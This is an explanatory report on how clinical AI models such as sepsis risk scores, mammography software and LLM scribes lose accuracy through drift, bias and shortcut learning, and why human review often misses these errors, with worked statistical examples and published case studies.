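# Error, bias and loss of accuracy in clinical AI over time, and the limits of human review

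## Clinical AI models, how their accuracy is measured, and who checks them

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that has learned patterns from past patients' records, images or text and applies them to new patients. Hospitals and clinics use it to estimate which patients will deteriorate, find suspicious areas on scans, suggest diagnoses and draft notes. They usually require a reviewer (a clinician or other staff member) to check the output before anyone acts on it. But a model can become less accurate, or less fair to some groups of patients, after a hospital starts using it, and the reviewer may not notice.

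The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 AI-enabled medical devices by the end of 2025, 331 of them that year (Lee and Youn, 2026, *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*). Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorisations from 2023 to 2025. These figures do not measure use, since a hospital may never buy an authorised device, and they leave out much clinical AI. The risk scores in emergency departments are often local products outside regulation, as are many of the general-purpose language models in primary care (Toro-Tobon, 2026, *Clinician in the loop*).

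### Three kinds of system

A risk score condenses a patient's record into one number. The Epic Sepsis Model, a prominent example, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released the second version of the model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by the company's count, 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Every 15 minutes the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, with higher scores meaning higher risk. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score is not a probability, so a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. Each hospital picks a threshold,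 and a score above it sets off an alert.

The reviewer sees an alert and a number. To check them, the reviewer has to look at the patient's blood pressure, temperature and blood tests, perhaps order a culture, and judge whether an infection is developing. It may be too early to tell. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the median time from a correct prediction to the onset of sepsis ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours, and until onset a correct alert can look the same as a false one. When the score is low, no alert appears, so the reviewer has nothing to check.

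Some clinical AI models analyze medical scans. In German breast cancer screening, two radiologists independently read four X-ray images per woman, and a conference of radiologists settles any case that either of them finds suspicious. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied software that tags the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious ones, it shows no alert until the radiologist has finished an unaided reading. If the radiologist judges such an examination harmless, an alert then marks the suspicious region, and the radiologist must accept or reject the suggestion. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) describe a Swedish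 trial that used AI to decide whether one radiologist or two should read each examination and to support detection.

In screening mammography, the radiologist checks the model's output by looking at the same images the model used. A marked region gives the radiologist a specific area to judge, but checking a "normal" tag properly means reading all four images as though the tag did not exist. Confirmation comes later, from a biopsy or from a cancer that is diagnosed between screening rounds.

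The third kind of system is the large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can answer questions and write prose. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, runs a tool called AI Consult on GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works. When a clinician finishes typing in a field of the record, such as the history or the diagnosis, the software sends the record so far to the LLM, along with local guidelines and worked examples. The LLM returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician may ignore, and red as a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. One Kenyan clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a child who needed a specialist.

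AI Consult uses an LLM to check the clinician's work, and the clinician must then check its advice against medical knowledge, the guidelines and the patient in the room. The LLM works only from what the clinician typed, so a symptom that nobody recorded cannot affect its advice.

Some LLMs draft the note of a consultation from a recording of the conversation, and the physician corrects and signs the draft. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports physicians' assessments of 356 such drafts at the University of California, Davis. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations (statements with no basis in the visit) in 11.5%, and real remarks wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. One draft added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, and another listed a spouse's anxiety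 medication as the patient's. About 5% of the drafts contained an error that the physician rated as a serious danger if left uncorrected. Reviewers read fluent, finished prose and check it mainly against memory, and in this study they did so a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. Omissions are the hardest errors to catch this way because there is no wrong text to notice.

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve all these kinds of output, according to Toro-Tobon, who disputes that this is a dependable safeguard. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's role as shifting from decision-maker to "AI reviewer", the "final filter" for what the model produces.

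### What makes a model complex

The first Epic Sepsis Model was a logistic regression, which essentially multiplies each of a patient's measurements by a fixed weight and adds the results. Anyone with the list of weights can see what raised a score. The second version combines many small decision trees and uses 66 inputs, which its developers chose from 900 candidates. In this version, the effect of one blood test depends on the values of other inputs, so a short list of weights cannot describe it.

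*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* identifies the software in the Swedish trial as a convolutional neural network. This kind of network takes an image's pixels as input and learns during training which combinations of them help to predict cancer. Nobody chose these features, and radiologists have no name for many of them.

Different versions of a model add to the complexity. Each hospital can tune Epic's second model on its own past patients, while more than 100 organisations still run the first. Wong and colleagues found that the threshold score for catching 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a score of 20 was above the threshold only at Michigan. Penda built AI Consult so that it could replace the underlying LLM with a newer or cheaper one. An LLM can also change while keeping the same name. *Keeping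 Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a test in which researchers put the same radiology examination questions to GPT-4 several months apart and got a different answer 25.5% of the time.

Finally, several models may work in a chain. According to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, the note-writing tool at Singapore General Hospital first turns speech into text and then passes the text to GPT-4o, which processes any transcription errors as if they were correct. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that the stomach drug pantoprazole was transcribed in Dutch as *plantenzorg*, "plant care". That error is easy to spot, but a plausible wrong drug name would not be, and the finished note does not show which step failed.

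### Measuring accuracy: a sepsis example

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients and 700 (7%) of them develop sepsis. Its sepsis risk score has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 560 of 700, which leaves 140 missed. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition that the model does not flag, here 8,370 of 9,300. The other 930 patients trigger false alarms.

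| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 560 | 930 | 1,490 |
| No alarm | 140 | 8,370 | 8,510 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. Here it is 560 of 1,490, or about 38%. A reviewer who follows up every alarm will find that more than six in ten of those patients don't have sepsis. About one in 61 patients without an alarm has sepsis.

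Overall accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, is a poor guide when a condition is uncommon. The model in the example classifies 8,930 patients correctly, or 89.3%. A model that never raised an alarm would be correct for 93% of patients but miss everyone with the condition. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a practical guide for clinicians, warns against the measure for this reason.

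Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. With prevalence written as *p*:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

If only 2.2% of the patients developed sepsis, the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would give 176 correct alarms and 978 false ones, and the share of correct alarms would fall from 38% to 15%. Sepsis rates at the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alarms at those systems were correct, so the real model's alarms were less reliable than the example suggests.

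These measures all depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more cases but adds false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a single threshold. It measures discrimination, or how well the model ranks patients, as the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The example contains 700 × 9,300, or 6.51 million, such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.90 would mean that the patient with sepsis scores higher in 90% of them. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

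When clinicians act on the size of a risk, a model needs good calibration as well as good ranking. Calibration is the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20% should develop it. If every predicted risk fell to half its correct value, the order of the patients, and therefore the AUROC, would stay the same. But a patient with a true risk of 20% would now show 10%, and a hospital that alerts at 15% would get no alert for that patient. *Beyond AUC*, a guide to prediction models in cancer care, advises against using a model that ranks well but has poor calibration and brings no net benefit over existing practice.

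The unit of counting can also greatly change the results, even when the model stays the same. Tuttle and colleagues tested the Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They first used one score per stay, taking the highest from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest from the whole stay for the rest. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They also judged each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a reviewer on the ward experiences. The AUROC then fell to 0.62, and false alerts rose to 24 for every true one.

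The other choice is the label, the recorded outcome that serves as the right answer. Sepsis has no single decisive test, so researchers infer it from orders for cultures and antibiotics together with signs of organ failure. The Boston study and the four-system study cite the same international definition but scored organ failure differently. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that one model's discrimination, precision and warning time varied substantially with the definition.

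### Error, bias and drift

The 140 missed cases and 930 false alarms in the example occur when the model works exactly as its developers expected. Guan and colleagues point out that a rare anomaly, such as an unreadable image or extreme laboratory value, can also produce a confident wrong answer. LLMs can also hallucinate. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* reports hallucinations in 3.4% of encounters in a review of 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics, mostly wrongly expanded acronyms or mistaken drug names. In principle, a reviewer can catch any of these errors by examining a single case closely.

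Algorithmic bias means systematically worse errors for one group of patients than for another, and it can't be detected from a single case. In the Boston study, the Epic model caught 62% of sepsis cases overall, but 67% among patients over 69 and only 35% among those under 34. It also gave false alarms for about a third of the older patients who never developed sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% of the younger ones. Which group fares worse depends on whether missed cases or false alarms do more harm. Sepsis was also ten times as common in the older group, and using a single alarm threshold for both groups tends to produce this kind of difference. Wong and colleagues likewise found that performance varied with the underlying sepsis rate, with no major further differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity.

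Drift is a change in the data a model receives, or in what those data mean, after developers have built the model. The patients may change, the condition may become more or less common, or the same measurements may come to mean something different. Errors usually become more frequent as a result. If sensitivity in the example fell from 80% to 70% over two years, the hospital would miss 210 cases instead of 140, and each of the extra 70 would look to the reviewer like an ordinary miss.

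## Drift: how an unchanged model loses accuracy as care changes around it

Most clinical models stay fixed once a hospital installs them, although an LLM that its vendor updates is an exception. A formula that gives a patient's blood results a score of 30 in January will give identical results the same score in December. When a fixed model becomes less accurate, the cause is a change in the patients it scores, the instruments that measure them or the way staff record the data.

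### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let *X* stand for the inputs a model receives, such as age, heart rate or the pixels of a scan, and *Y* for the outcome it predicts. The joint distribution P(*X*, *Y*) describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. It factors in two ways:

P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*X*) × P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y*) × P(*X* | *Y*)

A risk model is meant to estimate P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Guan and colleagues define each type of shift by which factor changes and which stays the same, as do Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*.

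In covariate shift, P(*X*) changes while P(*Y* | *X*) stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, with no change in how doctors diagnose the disease. The model can lose accuracy even though a patient with given inputs has the same risk as before, because it only approximates P(*Y* | *X*), and does so best for the kinds of patient most common in its training data. If few training patients were under 30, its estimates for that age group may always have been poor, and the hospital finds out only when more young patients arrive.

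In label shift, P(*Y*) changes while P(*X* | *Y*) stays the same. Dolin and colleagues give the example of seasonal flu, which is more common in winter but causes much the same symptoms in any month.

The sepsis example shows how label shift can leave a reviewer with a larger share of false alarms. Suppose the share of patients who develop sepsis halves, from 7% to 3.5%, while the model keeps its sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%. Of 10,000 patients, 350 now develop sepsis, and the model flags 280 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 9,650, producing 965 false alarms. Only 280 of the 1,245 alarms are correct, or about 22%, compared with 38% before. The ward has only about a sixth fewer alarms to review but finds half as many cases from them.

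Label shift also makes the predicted risks wrong, by an amount that Bayes' theorem gives exactly. The odds of sepsis for every patient change by the same factor, the new overall odds divided by the old:

(0.035 / 0.965) / (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.48

If a well-calibrated model gave a patient a 20% risk, the patient's odds were 0.25. The odds for such a patient are now about 0.12, a risk of 11%. Because everyone's odds fall by the same factor, the patients' ranking by risk does not change, and a single correction applied to all the scores would fix them.

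In concept drift, P(*Y* | *X*) changes, so patients with the same inputs now have a different chance of the outcome. In the strict definition, P(*X*) stays fixed. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of a working group at the UK medicines regulator. Its examples include a revised diagnostic threshold for HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, and the move from one edition of the international disease codes to the next. In both cases, a patient can receive a different diagnosis without any physical change, and a model that learned the old rule will be marked wrong under the new one.

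Real incidents can fit more than one definition. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast-screening model whose recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests) tripled after a software update to the mammography machine, although the model itself had not changed. The paper classes this as covariate drift because the update changed the brightness of the pixels. But if the same tissue now produces different pixels, a given set of pixel values now represents different tissue, and the chance of cancer given those values may have changed too. Early COVID-19 models had no input for vaccination, so after the vaccines arrived, two patients with identical inputs could face very different risks. The paper also lists this under covariate drift, although by the formula it is a change in P(*Y* | *X*).

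### Changes in workflow

A model can also lose accuracy when the patients and their diseases stay the same but staff record or report the data differently. Nurses may start to enter vital signs at the end of a shift, or a laboratory may return results an hour later than before. The model then calculates its score from a blank field or an old value. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) calls this workflow-induced drift and separates it from changes in the patient population.

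Models learn from blank and outdated fields. Doctors order a lactate test, which can reveal failing circulation, mostly for patients who worry them, so in past records, patients with a missing or old lactate result tended to be doing well. A model can use that pattern to predict risk, but the pattern depends on doctors' ordering habits rather than on a measurement of the patient's body.

BEACON, a model in the intensive care unit at the University Hospital of Bern, predicts circulatory and respiratory failure and recalculates its scores every five minutes. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) examined its predictions for patients whose circulation did fail within the next eight hours. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A clinician could easily take such a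 fall as a sign of recovery when the only change was that nobody had repeated the test.

BEACON's developers had looked for this problem before the hospital used the model and found only a minor effect. But their analysis left out the moments when a lactate or blood pressure reading was missing, which is when the problem is worst. The Bern data cover only about three months, so they do not show a decline over time, but they do show that scores would fall for equally ill patients if the unit began to order lactate tests less often.

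### How a good ranking can hide wrong risks

Predicted risks can be wrong without any change in the AUROC, as when every risk is halved. Researchers usually describe calibration errors with two numbers, an intercept *a* and a slope *b*. They take the log-odds of each predicted risk *p* and fit a line to the risk *r* that patients turn out to have:

ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

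Perfect calibration means an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. An intercept below 0 with a slope of 1 means the model overstates everyone's risk. A slope below 1 means its predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients.

Take a slope of 0.71, and set the intercept to zero for illustration. A predicted risk of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Multiplying by 0.71 gives 0.984, which converts back to a risk of about 73%. The same steps for other predictions give:

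| Predicted risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 73% |

The model still ranks patients in the same order, but the effect on care can be large. At a hospital that alerts staff at 15%, every patient with a predicted risk between 8% and 15% now has an actual risk above 15% but doesn't trigger an alert. At the low end, where most hospital patients are, the predicted risk is less than half the true risk.

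Guan and colleagues cite a study that followed seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models went on ranking patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks moved away from the observed rates. The study's researchers traced this to changes in how often the injury occurred and in how the inputs related to it.

A model can lose accuracy even when its patients look no different. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* describes a model that its developers applied, unchanged, to 152 later patients. Neither the rate of severe thirst nor any of the six inputs differed significantly from the original group. The AUROC was high, at 0.88, but the calibration slope was 0.58, which means the predictions were too extreme, and the intercept was −1.23. The sample is small, and drift may not be the cause, because a model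 that fits its original patients too closely also tends to give extreme predictions for new ones.

A model's ranking of patients can even improve while its risk estimates become less accurate. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a model that uses what the triage nurse records to predict whether an emergency patient will need admission. They trained it on 133,814 visits to a hospital in Perth, Western Australia, in 2016 and 2017, then ran it without retraining on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

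The AUROC was 0.860 on the training data and averaged 0.875 over the next six years. The calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, rose from 0.012 to 0.047. The model was intended for bed managers, who would add up the predicted risks of everyone in the department to forecast how many beds the hospital needs. Errors in the same direction accumulate in that sum instead of largely cancelling out, as random errors do. The forecast was off by 0.04 beds a day on the training data and by an average of 7.4 beds a day afterwards, at a hospital that admitted roughly 60 emergency patients a day.

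The 0.04 figure exaggerates the decline, because models nearly always do well on the data they were trained on. But the error also grew over the six test years and was worst in early 2022, during the state's first large wave of COVID-19. Retraining the model every three or six months cut the average error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds, but the error still rose over time.

### Four unaltered systems, followed for 18 to 24 months

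While Williams and colleagues worked with past records, Kopanitsa followed four systems that staff at a large healthcare organisation were using for real patients. System A predicts which inpatients will need intensive care within 24 hours, and produced 1.24 million predictions for about 105,000 patients. System B predicts sepsis in the emergency department and on the wards. System C supports diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics, mainly using laboratory results. System D uses measurements from CT and MR scans to predict an adverse outcome within 30 days.

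Kopanitsa included only systems whose models, inputs, alert thresholds and intended use stayed the same throughout the study. The comparison uses data from three periods: validation before deployment, the first six months of use, and all use after that.

| System | Slope: validation | Slope: first 6 months | Slope: later | AUROC: validation | AUROC: first 6 months | AUROC: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
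| A (deterioration) | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| C (diagnosis) | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| D (scan-based risk) | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

All four systems got worse on both measures. In System A, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, which is within the margin of error, but the calibration slope had fallen to 0.88, well outside it. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have had little reason for concern during that time, even though the predicted risks were already wrong.

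System A's intercept also fell, from 0.02 to −0.18 and then to −0.36. If the last slope and intercept describe a single fitted line, a predicted risk of 80% corresponded to an actual risk of about 65%, and a predicted 5% to about 8%. The system overstated the risk for patients at the top of its list, whom the ward team reviews first.

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails earlier and more consistently than ranking. The figures support this for Systems A and B, but less well for System D. System D's AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall, the largest fall of the four systems, while its early calibration slope of 0.95 was still compatible with perfect calibration. A hospital that monitored only calibration would have been slow to notice System D's decline.

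A change in how common the outcome was cannot explain much of the decline in System A. The share of patients who needed intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. A pure label shift of that size would move the calibration intercept by about 0.05 and leave the calibration slope at 1.

Kopanitsa tested other explanations by measuring how closely the calibration slope followed various changes in the data. For System A, the standardised coefficient for missing inputs was −0.42, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in missing inputs went with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the slope. The coefficient was −0.35 for delays in the data and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for patient demographics. The link with demographics was just as weak in the other three systems. In System D, the strongest link was with changes in which inputs were available (−0.37).

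In Systems A and B, missing data increased most for recent vital signs, laboratory results that were still pending when the model ran, and fields that staff fill in as they complete their work. A change in routine would affect these inputs first. The link with missing inputs had the same direction in all 12 versions of the analysis that Kopanitsa tried, while the link with demographics was that consistent in six.

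These numbers support only cautious conclusions. All four systems belong to one organisation, and Kopanitsa keeps them anonymous, so outsiders cannot compare them with the same products elsewhere. The coefficients are also only associations, and two things that both worsen steadily over 18 to 24 months will appear linked even if neither causes the other, although the pooled analysis did adjust for time.

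Part of the first drop may come from the move to live data rather than from drift. Retrospective data are often more complete than live data, because staff fill in some fields days after the model would have needed them. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed* describes this problem at a large National Health Service trust in England. Two models performed steadily across eight months of retrospective data, then did worse in live use. The one that relied on pre-assessment fields declined more because those fields were often still empty. If Kopanitsa's validation data were similarly complete, the move to live data explains some of the early decline, but not the further decline after the first six months.

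Staff who acted on a high score may also have prevented the outcome it predicted, which would make a correct prediction look like an overestimate. Kopanitsa acknowledges this possibility but did not model it. This effect cannot fully explain calibration drift, because the Perth model's calibration worsened even though the model never influenced care.

### A new test kit at Clalit

The size of a change in the data is a poor guide to its effect on predictions. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which chronically ill patients will need hospital care within a year. Nurses follow up with patients every six months to two years, prioritizing those at higher risk. One input is the patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood.

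In March 2023, Clalit switched all its LDH testing to a new kit, which gave systematically different readings even though the patients' blood had not changed. Noori and colleagues report that Clalit detected the shift in mid-2023 by monitoring the model's inputs, and an investigation traced it to the kit. The distribution of LDH values kept moving for 18 months. The model uses each patient's most recent result, so the old readings presumably remained in the data until those patients were tested again.

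Clalit then calculated the predictions with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the predicted risk was off by no more than 0.1 percentage points (the difference between 20.0% and 20.1%) for just over 90% of patients, and by more than a full point for about 1%.

Noori and colleagues seem to overstate the effect when they present this case as evidence that small shifts can grow into clinically meaningful errors. An error of one point could move a few patients up or down a list for nurse visits, but the calculation covered risk scores and not visits or hospital admissions, so it does not show that anyone received worse care. They argue more convincingly that the same shift in a more influential input could have mattered more. LDH was one of 48 inputs and evidently had little influence. The mammography update affected the whole image, and recalls rose threefold.

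### Whether every model decays

Writers on AI often cite a finding that 91% of models get worse with time. It comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which applied four standard types of model to 32 datasets, making 128 model-dataset pairs. For each pair, the researchers picked a random date, trained the model on data from the year before it, and tested the model on data from some later time. They divided the later error by the error at the start. They repeated this thousands of times with different dates to plot how the error changed with the model's age, and found some form of degradation in 91% of the pairs.

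Only four of the 32 datasets came from health care, and those covered delays at outpatient facilities. The others covered flight delays at 15 American airports, the prices of 11 stocks, and the weather in Basel. None of the models diagnosed a disease or estimated a patient's risk, so the 91% figure is not an estimate of the share of clinical tools that lose accuracy over time.

The study also found that decay depends on the combination of model and data. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then began to fail, while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. One model of patient traffic kept almost the same error for several years even though the data drifted downwards. Vela and colleagues conclude that users cannot tell from drift in the data alone when a model needs retraining.

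Studies of clinical models also give mixed results. Guan and colleagues cite one that used British data from 2012 to 2019 and found strong evidence of decline in five heart surgery risk models. They cite another, based on 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, in which models that predict in-hospital death stayed effective for more than a year before gradually getting worse.

Other models have stayed accurate for longer. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports on ten versions of a model for Hong Kong's public hospitals, each trained on a single year of admissions between 2008 and 2017. On patients from 2018, the version with the oldest data had an AUROC of 0.852 and the version with the newest had 0.878, so ten years of changes in intensive care had lowered the AUROC by less than 0.03. The best version, at 0.881, used data from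 2013. In Catalonia, a model that predicts which patients with depression will later be diagnosed with bipolar disorder ranked patients from 2016 to 2019 almost as well as those from 2010 to 2015, according to *Predictors of conversion from major depressive disorder to bipolar disorder*. Its C-statistic, a measure similar to the AUROC for outcomes that occur over time, fell from 0.747 to 0.741.

However, these measures only assess how well a model ranks patients. Kidney-injury models also had stable ranking performance for nine years while their predicted risks became inaccurate. A stable AUROC is good evidence that a model still works for sorting patients into a queue, but it is weak evidence when users act on the predicted percentage.

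Accuracy can also fall briefly and then recover. At the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, Noori and colleagues studied a model from Epic Systems that predicts which patients will miss an appointment. On days with heat waves, flash floods or winter storms, the rate of missed appointments rose by about 5.5 percentage points on average, and the model's AUROC fell by as much as 0.084 from an already modest 0.646. Retraining the model after each event would make no sense, since patients presumably return to their usual behaviour when the weather improves.

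Some drift does no harm because the model does not use the part of the data that changed. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* with two public neural networks for chest X-rays. Each network condenses an image into 1,024 numbers, *h*, then computes its outputs as *Wh* + *b*, where *W* and *b* are fixed. A change in *h* that *W* multiplies to zero does not affect the outputs. For the five findings they studied, only five of the 1,024 independent directions in which *h* can move have any effect. When they shifted *h* along directions with no effect, a statistical test on *h* detected the shift in all six trials, although every prediction stayed the same to within rounding error.

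That experiment was artificial, but something similar may have happened at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, when COVID-19 arrived. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) covers 239,235 chest X-rays from before and during the pandemic, and a model that checks them for 14 findings. Statistical tests detected the change in the images after some delay, but the model's average AUROC across the 14 findings barely changed.

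The average score may hide a loss of accuracy on individual findings. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for individual findings were more sensitive. If a model got worse at detecting one disease and slightly better at detecting several others, the average could stay the same.

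## Why errors are harder to see in more complex models

Any model can lose accuracy as care changes, but a reviewer may notice the loss more easily in some models than in others. A simple bedside score, for example, might add weighted points for age, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and lactate. A clinician can read all five values, redo the sum and ask whether each value fits the patient. More complex models differ from such a score in several ways, and each difference can hide errors in its own way.

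### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, a model bases its predictions on a cue that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not part of the disease. The model works until the cue disappears or starts to appear among healthy patients. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on detecting such cues, mentions models that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Patients usually get a drain after a doctor has found the collapse, so the shortcut is least useful for patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

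In the classic demonstration, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A convolutional network trained on X-rays from both had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

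Even the 0.931 was misleading, because the same network had an AUROC of only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The pooled AUROC compares each patient who had pneumonia with each patient who didn't, and in about 73% of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gets all of those pairs right and achieved an AUROC of 0.861. The network also had access to the patient's hospital system through the images, because a similar network could identify it for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two sources.

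To test this explanation, the researchers drew samples that differed only in their pneumonia rates. When both hospital systems had a rate of 5%, the network did about as well in Indiana as on data from those two systems. When one system had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the AUROC rose on data from the two systems but not in Indiana.

More recent work shows that the cue can be too subtle for people to see. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) examines scanners of the same make and model that use laser pulses and ultrasound to map blood in tissue. Even after the researchers corrected the visible differences between the images, a network could identify with perfect accuracy which of two scanners had produced an image. They then trained networks to detect narrowed arteries, varying how often the disease coincided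 with one scanner. A network trained on a moderate link did well on test images with the same link, but got steadily worse as the link weakened and then reversed. When a network was trained on the strongest possible link, its predictions depended only on the scanner. Photoacoustic imaging is new and its datasets are small, so networks may be more prone to such shortcuts there than in ordinary radiology.

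Large datasets have not removed the problem in pathology. A pathology foundation model is a large network that developers train on a huge collection of tissue images and then adapt to particular tasks. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten of them on images of five tissue types from five medical centres. For each image, they found the 50 others that the model represented most similarly, then counted how many showed the same tissue type and how many came from the same centre. Tissue-type matches outnumbered centre matches for only one model, Virchow2, by a ratio of 1.2 to 1.

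A simple classifier using the representations of another model, Phikon-v2, could identify the centre an image came from 99% of the time and the tissue type 83% of the time. When Phikon-v2's representation led to the wrong tissue type, the closest image of that wrong type came from the patient's own centre in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model can contain information about the hospital without using it for a diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses are better evidence that a model uses this information. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) tested 20 foundation models in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* and found weaknesses in all of them. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute whose researchers took part, reports that a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant piece of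 tissue as normal. The tissue came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy samples.

A pathologist who examines that tissue can correct the diagnosis but cannot see that the hospital's stain or scanner caused the error, and so has no reason to suspect the model's other results from the same hospital. Accuracy tests can also miss the cause. *Mask of Truth*, which covered parts of medical images to see what networks relied on, found that AUROC did not reveal shortcut learning in glaucoma detection.

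Differences between scanners cannot affect the bedside score because it does not use images. A simple score can still contain a shortcut, for example if it gives points for whether a doctor ordered a lactate test. But a clinician could see that item in the score's short list and question it.

### Underspecification

A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the usual source but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A simple analogy is finding two numbers that add up to 10. Three and seven work, and so do five and five. The sum gives no reason to prefer either pair, but the choice matters if someone later uses only the first number.

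Versions of a neural network that perform alike on familiar data can perform differently on new data, because training begins from random numbers. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training, and tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The AUROC varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test. Two versions had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with that camera would therefore get risk estimates that depended partly on the random starting values.

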